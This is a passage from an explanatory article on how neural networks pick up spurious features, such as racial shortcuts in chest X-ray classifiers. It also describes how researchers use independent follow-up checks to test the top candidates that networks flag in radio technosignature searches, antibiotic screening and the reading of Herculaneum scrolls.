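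Cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs lowered the probe's result on CheXpert to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis there (0.738 instead of 0.742). Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the probe's result further, to 0.57, but also lowered the diagnosis result to 0.70. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping to reduce racial shortcuts. However, cropping did not change the probe's result on MIMIC-CXR itself, so the information about race was still there and may only have become harder to transfer to another hospital.

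If a network passes external validation, the link between the feature and the label also holds at the new sites, so it isn't specific to the first hospital. The feature could still come from how the data were recorded, as patient positioning did in the COVID-19 X-rays.

The result also depends on which places researchers choose. Gichoya and colleagues ran all their external tests of chest X-rays between American hospitals. *Lost in Translation* (2026) took classifiers trained on three American collections of chest X-rays and tested them on seven collections from abroad, including some from Brazil, India and Japan. The classifiers for sex and age generalized well, but those for race did not. The networks may have learned something specific to American hospitals, or the labels may have changed meaning, since people in Brazil and the United States sort themselves into different racial categories.

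To separate the effect of the patient's body from the effect of how the X-ray was recorded, researchers would have to vary one and keep the other fixed. They could run a simple version of this test on patients who already have X-rays taken in both directions. If the predicted race often changed with the direction, the recording would be at least partly responsible for the prediction.

### Useful for one purpose, spurious for another

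Whether a feature is spurious depends on the property being predicted. The unknown feature in the X-rays is a reliable sign of the race that a patient in an American hospital would report, but it can cause serious errors in a classifier meant to detect a disease.

Suppose that in the training hospital, 20% of patients from group A have the disease, compared with 10% from group B. A classifier that recognizes the group can reduce its error by starting from these rates. If the appearance of the lungs multiplies the odds by four, the classifier gives a patient from group A a 50% probability of disease and one from group B 31%. In a new hospital where the rate is 15% in both groups, the correct probability for both patients is 41%. With a threshold of 40%, the classifier would wrongly clear the patient from group B.

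*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) found that standard X-ray classifiers underdiagnosed Black patients, meaning that they wrongly declared sick patients healthy. The paper points out that such errors can leave patients without treatment when they need it most. Gichoya and colleagues drew on such findings when they wrote that networks appear to use their ability to recognize race, although their own experiments did not test this.

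Other evidence is mixed. Sutariya and Petersen report that the gaps tend to disappear once researchers account for differences in age, sex and disease. They also report that single-disease networks encode race about as strongly as a network trained only on ordinary photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose added little or no reliance on race as a shortcut. But MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024) describes research in which disease classifiers seemed to use race, sex and age as shortcuts.

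A gap in error rates does not prove that a classifier has learned such a shortcut. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared many chest X-ray models for 13 findings. With one threshold for everyone, the share of healthy patients flagged as ill usually differed by race, typically by 9 or 10 percentage points, but the AUROC did not differ significantly. The gaps were the same size in models whose encoder had random weights and so had learned nothing about X-rays or race.

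Such a gap can arise when one group's scores are all slightly higher. If healthy patients' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 in one group and 0.3 in another, a threshold of 1.5 flags 6.7% of the healthy patients in the first group and 11.5% in the second. The scores can still rank patients equally well within each group, much as some of the scale bars left the ranking of moles and melanomas roughly unchanged.

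A feature can also be a valid sign of the target property without giving the user any new information. Poplin and colleagues used retinal photographs to predict who would have a heart attack or another major cardiac event within five years, with an AUROC of 0.70. A standard European risk calculator, which uses data such as age and blood pressure, reached 0.72 with or without the network's prediction. The photographs could therefore help a clinic that lacks this data, but they would add little for a doctor who already has it.

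## Follow-up observations of top-scoring candidates

A doctor can order a biopsy to find out whether a high-scoring mole is a melanoma. Researchers who use networks to search for alien transmitters, new drugs or lost texts also have to test their best candidates independently of the network, and some researchers have much better tests than others.

### A network that searches for artificial radio signals

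Astronomers use radio telescopes to search for technosignatures, or signs of technology beyond Earth. They usually look for a signal only a few hertz wide, because no known natural source produces one. Its frequency should also drift slowly as Earth and the transmitter's planet move. Human technology produces many narrow signals too, so nearly everything a search finds is interference.

Breakthrough Listen, a large search program that began in 2015, filters out interference by alternately pointing the telescope at a star and away from it. A typical set has six observations of about five minutes each. A signal from the star should appear only in the three on-target observations. Interference usually gets in wherever the telescope points, so it tends to appear in all six.

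In *A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars*, Ma, Ng and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognize this pattern. They applied it to 1,004 sets of observations, more than 480 hours, from the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. Software cut these sets into about 115 million overlapping snippets, each covering a narrow frequency range.

The network was an autoencoder that compressed the picture of each observation from 8,192 numbers to eight and learned to rebuild it from them. Training also made the codes of on-target observations similar to each other when they contained the same simulated alien signal, and different from the off-target codes. A random forest, in which 1,000 decision trees vote, then used the codes to decide whether the snippet showed the right pattern.

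Nobody has a real alien signal to train on, so Ma and colleagues trained their system on simulated ones added to real recordings. On 24,000 new simulated snippets, the system had an AUROC of 0.9993. On the real data, it flagged 2.9 million snippets. The researchers dropped the most crowded frequencies and kept only signals with a confidence above 90%, which left 20,515. They inspected these by eye and chose eight, from five stars.

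Fewer than one in 2,000 of the high-confidence signals looked promising to the researchers. They suggest that the network sometimes responded more to the background than to the signal, and that adding simulated signals may have left artifacts in the training data that the network learned. The test with simulated snippets could not have revealed such a shortcut, because those snippets would have contained the same artifacts.

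### What a failed re-observation leaves open

The eight signals dated from 2016. In May 2022, Ma and colleagues observed the five stars again with the same setup and inspected all 72 events that their system returned. None resembled the original signals. Ma and colleagues concluded that the signals do not persist over time but did not settle what caused them.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much such a result should change anyone's mind:

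new odds = old odds × P(result if genuine) / P(result if interference)

An interfering transmitter that is on at random half of the time will match the on-off pattern once in 64 sets. A match therefore raises the odds of a genuine alien signal over interference by a factor of at most 64, which still leaves interference far more likely when it is millions of times more common than genuine signals.

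Let d be the probability that a second observation detects a genuine transmitter, and i the probability that interference produces a similar signal again. A failed re-observation multiplies the odds that the original signal came from a transmitter rather than interference by (1 − d) / (1 − i). If i is close to zero, this factor is about 1 − d. For a beacon that is always on and strong enough to detect, d is near one, so the failure practically rules it out. For a transmitter that is detectable 1% of the time, the factor is about 0.99, so the failure is almost no evidence against it.

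Interference from a passing satellite would also be gone by the second observation, so researchers need positive evidence of interference to reject a brief signal.

### How researchers explained blc1

Researchers found such evidence for an earlier candidate, blc1. In *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (2021), Smith, Price and colleagues searched 26 hours of observations of Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun, made with the Parkes telescope in Australia. They used a conventional program, turboSETI, which looks for narrow drifting signals. It returned 4,172,702 hits, of which 5,160 appeared in several on-target observations but not in off-target observations. Only blc1 survived further filtering and visual inspection.

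The signal was near 982 megahertz, in a band reserved for aircraft, and lasted about five hours. Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, first looked for an ordinary transmitter that could explain it. They found none registered at that frequency in Australia. Cars and aircraft moving fast enough to produce the signal's frequency drift would not have stayed in range long enough, and the known satellites and space probes had the wrong drift.

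The off-target observations lasted 5 minutes, compared with 30 for the on-target ones, and were of objects that emit radio waves. Sheikh and colleagues calculated that these differences would make blc1 about three times harder to detect off target. It should still have been visible there if equally strong, but they found no clear trace of it.

Researchers observed Proxima Centauri again on three days in November 2020 and during the same week of the year in 2021, repeating the original schedule the second time. No signal appeared within 2 kilohertz of the original frequency. If the investigation had ended there, blc1 would have had the same uncertain status as the eight signals from the 2023 search.

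Sheikh and colleagues then searched the rest of the recorded spectrum for signals that had appeared at the same time and drifted in proportion to blc1. They found 111, and 36 of these looked strikingly like blc1 over the whole observation. Another 27 signals had the same shape but drifted in the opposite direction. All 63 lookalikes also appeared when the telescope pointed away from the star, so they were interference.

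An electronic effect called intermodulation can produce such a family of signals. When signals with frequencies f₁ and f₂ mix in an imperfect circuit, they create new ones at

m × f₁ + n × f₂

where m and n are whole numbers, positive or negative. Suppose that f₁ is steady and f₂ comes from a clock in a digital device that slowly speeds up. The signal at f₁ + f₂ then drifts upward, and the one at f₁ − f₂ drifts downward at the same rate. This would explain the mirrored lookalikes. In one group, the direction of drift changed around 1,400 megahertz, and the researchers found a strong, steady interfering signal at exactly that frequency.

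The spacing of two other groups of signals suggested a clock at 2.000004 megahertz. Sheikh and colleagues found that blc1 and three lookalikes were also separated by whole multiples of this frequency, to within about 100 hertz. An unrelated signal would match that closely about once in 10,000 times. Because the clock frequency came from other signals, they could not have adjusted it to fit blc1. They also found fainter signals near 982 megahertz on other days, and the three companion frequencies were active when those signals were present but not otherwise.

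Sheikh and colleagues concluded that blc1 was interference whose strength happened to vary in step with the telescope's schedule. They did not identify the devices responsible, but they could reject an alien origin without doing so. TurboSETI had picked the most interesting of perhaps hundreds of related signals, another example of selection favoring errors.

MacMahon and Czech (2026), in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, call blc1 the first signal to pass all the filters the program used at the time. Sheikh and colleagues afterward wrote a ten-step checklist that became the program's standard. Earlier searches had relied heavily on re-observation, and the checklist added searches for similar signals at other frequencies and in old recordings. One lesson MacMahon and Czech draw is that such a procedure must exist before a signal arrives.

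Newer instruments also improve on the on-off test. The MeerKAT telescope in South Africa can form 64 beams at once, so researchers can compare a star with other directions at the same moment. Interference that switches on and off in step with the telescope's pointing can then no longer be mistaken for a signal from the star. Two stations of the European LOFAR telescope, in Ireland and Sweden, have searched simultaneously, which helps exclude interference local to one site.

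A search that finds nothing is informative only if it could have detected a signal. MacMahon and Czech describe testing this with the two Voyager spacecraft, the most distant human-made objects. The program's systems at Green Bank and Parkes each detected faint transmissions from one of them.

### Larger searches without a surviving candidate

Painter, Croft and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Technosignature Search in the Breakthrough Listen Green Bank Telescope Archive*, searched observations of 2,623 stars without a neural network. They divided the data into narrow frequency blocks and calculated the kurtosis of each observation:

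kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / σ⁴ − 3

where x is the intensity at one time and frequency and σ is the standard deviation. It is close to zero for the noise they expected and higher if a few values are extreme, as when a block contains a narrow signal. They looked for blocks with high kurtosis on target and low kurtosis off target. After further filters, they inspected 14,168 blocks by eye and found 75 narrow, drifting signals that appeared strongly on target and not clearly off target.

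They attributed all 75 to probable interference, often because they found a nearly identical signal in observations of another star. For example, candidates from the stars HIP 100064 and HIP 54677 both had a frequency of 1412.48393 megahertz. Two unrelated civilizations are unlikely to choose the same frequency to nine digits, and even if they did, their planets' different motions would make the received frequencies differ.

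This search picked up five of the eight signals from 2023. Of the other three, one was too weak and two lay in crowded frequency ranges that the researchers had excluded. The search also found about 20 signals of similar quality from the same two stars as these three. The eight signals therefore look less exceptional than they did when Ma and colleagues chose them.

Finding no transmitter also limits how common transmitters can be. In the lowest frequency band, Painter and colleagues had data for 798 stars within about 160 light-years and concluded that at most 0.38% of such stars have a transmitter strong enough to detect. If the true share were 0.38%, the chance of finding none among 798 stars would be (1 − 0.0038)⁷⁹⁸, or about 5%. The limit applies only to continuous, narrow signals at the frequencies they analyzed.

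Pardo, Poznanski and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 100 billion spectrograms in *Using anomaly detection to search for technosignatures in Breakthrough Listen observations*. One score was higher for candidates at quiet frequencies, and another was higher for candidates whose on-target observations resembled one another more than they resembled the off-target ones. The researchers inspected nearly 20,000 candidates, including 3,000 chosen at random as a control.

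The scores made it easier to find signals that resembled the target, as intended. About 22% of the candidates that ranked highest on both scores looked promising at first glance, compared with fewer than 3% of the random candidates. But on a second inspection, all of the roughly 2,000 promising candidates turned out to be interference or instrument noise.

The most effective way to reject a candidate was to look at a longer period and a wider range of frequencies. Each spectrogram covered only about 220 hertz, so a fragment of a larger pattern could look like an isolated signal. An attribution map could not have revealed this, because the rest of the pattern lay outside the network's input.

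Pardo and colleagues did not inspect any of the eight signals from 2023. Two failed the first filter, and three came from observations that the researchers had discarded as too noisy. The other three ranked in the top few percent on both scores but were not selected, although one came very close. This search therefore neither confirms nor rejects the eight signals.

### Substructures as reasons in antibiotic screening

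Chemists can test a high-scoring molecule by adding it to bacteria and seeing whether they grow. Felix Wong, James Collins and their co-authors tested a network's predictions this way in a *Nature* paper. Wong and Collins summarize it in a research briefing, *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023).

The team tested 39,312 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and on three types of human cell. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms connected by bonds, to predict antibacterial activity and toxicity to human cells. They then used the networks to score another 12,076,365 compounds and kept those with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, suitable chemical properties and a structure unlike those of known antibiotics. This left 3,646 compounds, or about one in 3,300.

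To find out why a compound scored highly, a program repeatedly removed atoms and bonds and ran the network on what remained, looking for a small substructure that still accounted for much of the score. The team called this substructure a rationale. Carter and colleagues used a similar procedure on images and found that a network could make confident predictions from a few apparently meaningless pixels. A rationale could be equally meaningless, since it shows only that the substructure is enough for the network to give a high score.

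Chemists can also test a rationale. If the substructure is responsible for the activity, other compounds that contain it should tend to kill bacteria too. The team computed rationales for 380 of the remaining compounds and tested those compounds in the laboratory. They report that their approach substantially increased the share of predicted antibiotics that worked.

They then concentrated on two compounds that shared the same rationale. Both were effective against multidrug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, a dangerous form of *S. aureus*. One also reduced MRSA infections in two kinds of mouse experiment.

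A general poison would also stop bacteria from growing, so the growth test alone would not have identified a useful drug. The tests on human cells controlled for this. According to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, the new compounds attack bacterial membranes without substantially damaging human ones. They disrupt the difference in acidity and charge across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria use for energy.

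The networks had learned only from chemical structures and test results, so the rationale did not reveal this mechanism. The rationale did help the team recognize that two compounds belonged to one structural class and decide which class to study. The evidence that the compounds work comes from the tests in cultures and mice, and it would be just as good if the rationale were wrong. Lynn Silver, an outside expert, wrote in the briefing that the system "may well improve the odds" of finding new classes compared with random screening.

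### Protecting ink detection against invented letters

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned hundreds of papyrus scrolls in Herculaneum into charcoal. Unrolling them can destroy them, so researchers scan them with X-rays and flatten the layers on a computer. But the ink is mostly carbon too, and according to *Virtually Unrolling the Herculaneum Papyri by Diffeomorphic Spiral Fitting* (2025), it absorbs X-rays almost exactly as the charred papyrus does. Neural networks can sometimes detect ink that people can't see in the scans.

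When a network outputs a letter where people see only papyrus, the letter may be real ink or a false detection. A network trained on whole Greek letters might turn a few cracks into a convincing alpha. The rules of the Vesuvius Challenge, an open competition that began in 2023, therefore strongly discouraged teams from using input windows larger than 0.5 by 0.5 millimeters, or 64 by 64 pixels in a typical scan. A window that small can show part of a stroke but not a whole letter.

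Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026) describe the current method in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*. Their networks predict only whether there is ink at each point and never train on letters or words. The first training labels came from already opened scroll fragments, whose ink is visible in infrared photographs. The researchers aligned these photographs with X-ray scans of the same fragments.

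To adapt the networks to sealed scrolls, people then marked probable ink on the flattened scans, partly using an earlier network's output. A false stroke could therefore become a training label, and the network could predict it with greater confidence in the next round. Angelotti and colleagues chose the labels conservatively, and the small windows make it hard for the network to learn the shapes of letters, but running the same network again would not reveal such a mistake.

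The letters are a better test of whether the strokes are real, because cracks or fibers could cause false strokes but would be very unlikely to form grammatical Greek over many lines. A network whose input covers less than a letter at a time also cannot arrange its errors into words. Human readers can mistake such errors for words, so the competition had a technical team review the methods and an independent team of papyrologists, specialists in ancient papyri, review the text.

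The organizers also set the standard for success in advance, so nobody could lower it after seeing a few promising letters. According to The Conversation, the grand prize required four passages of 140 characters with 85% of the characters readable, and a team achieved this by the end of 2023.

Angelotti and colleagues have since read all of the surviving text of one sealed scroll, PHerc. 1667, a first for this collection. The text comes from the lower parts of 22 columns and seems to discuss ethics from a Stoic point of view. They accept a reading only if the flattened surface follows the real papyrus layer, the letter looks the same in repeated images or network runs, and other readers agree. Nine papyrologists transcribed and checked the text. They marked uncertain letters with a dot and left about 33 of the 860 square centimeters undeciphered. The team also found the title and author of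 another scroll, Book 8 of *On Gods* by the philosopher Philodemus.

A new scan of the scroll from the 2023 prize is the most direct check. At a resolution of 2.4 micrometers, ink appears as bright deposits on the papyrus, so people can compare the network's strokes with ink they can see. For scrolls whose ink is still hard to see, the evidence that the strokes are real depends on the other safeguards.

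Researchers are also learning what the networks may detect when the ink has no visible contrast. Earlier studies of opened fragments found traces of metal in some inks and slight changes in the papyrus surface where people had written. *Ink Detection from Surface Topography of the Herculaneum Papyri* (2026) isolates the surface changes by training a network on height alone, with labels from ordinary photographs. A physical cause like this helps explain how a network could find writing that people miss.

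### What made a check decisive

By Bayes' rule, a check is decisive when its result would be likely for a genuine candidate and very unlikely for a spurious one, or the reverse. The checks in these cases differ greatly in this respect:

| Check | If the candidate is genuine | If the cause is spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing on and off the star | Matches the pattern | Sometimes matches |
| Observing the star again | Reappears if still transmitting | Usually absent |
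| Looking for related signals off target | Probably none | Often many |
| Growing bacteria with the compound | Growth stops | Growth also stops with a general poison |
| Exposing human cells to the compound | Little damage | A general poison kills them |
| Scanning the scroll in finer detail | Visible ink under the strokes | No ink there |

blc1 passed the on-off test because interference can pass it too. The related signals settled the question because a transmitter near another star would have no reason to share a clock with interference on Earth.

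Follow-ups should therefore also be independent of the original result. Ma and colleagues ran the same network on the new observations, which was a sensible way to look for a similar signal, but if the signal had reappeared, they would have needed a second telescope to rule out local interference. A test in bacterial culture does not use the software that chose the compound, so the test and the network are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The finer scan of the scroll is also good evidence, although researchers still have to locate and flatten the papyrus correctly.

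A prediction fixed in advance protects against a different error: choosing the test after seeing which one the candidate passes. The networks ranked the antibiotics before anyone tested them, and the scroll prize had a numerical standard. Selecting eight radio signals by eye from 20,515 was a reasonable way to decide where to point the telescope next, but it did not test the signals.

Explanations had different uses in these cases. For blc1, explaining how the signal arose was enough to reject it. In the antibiotic study, explaining the scores suggested which compounds to examine together. For the scrolls, the researchers limited what the network could respond to before they used it, so whole words in its output were evidence of real writing. The eight signals of 2023 have no known source and have not been detected again. A map of the features behind the network's scores could help identify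 an artifact from the simulated training signals, but it could not distinguish a transmitter near another star from a satellite that produced the same recording.
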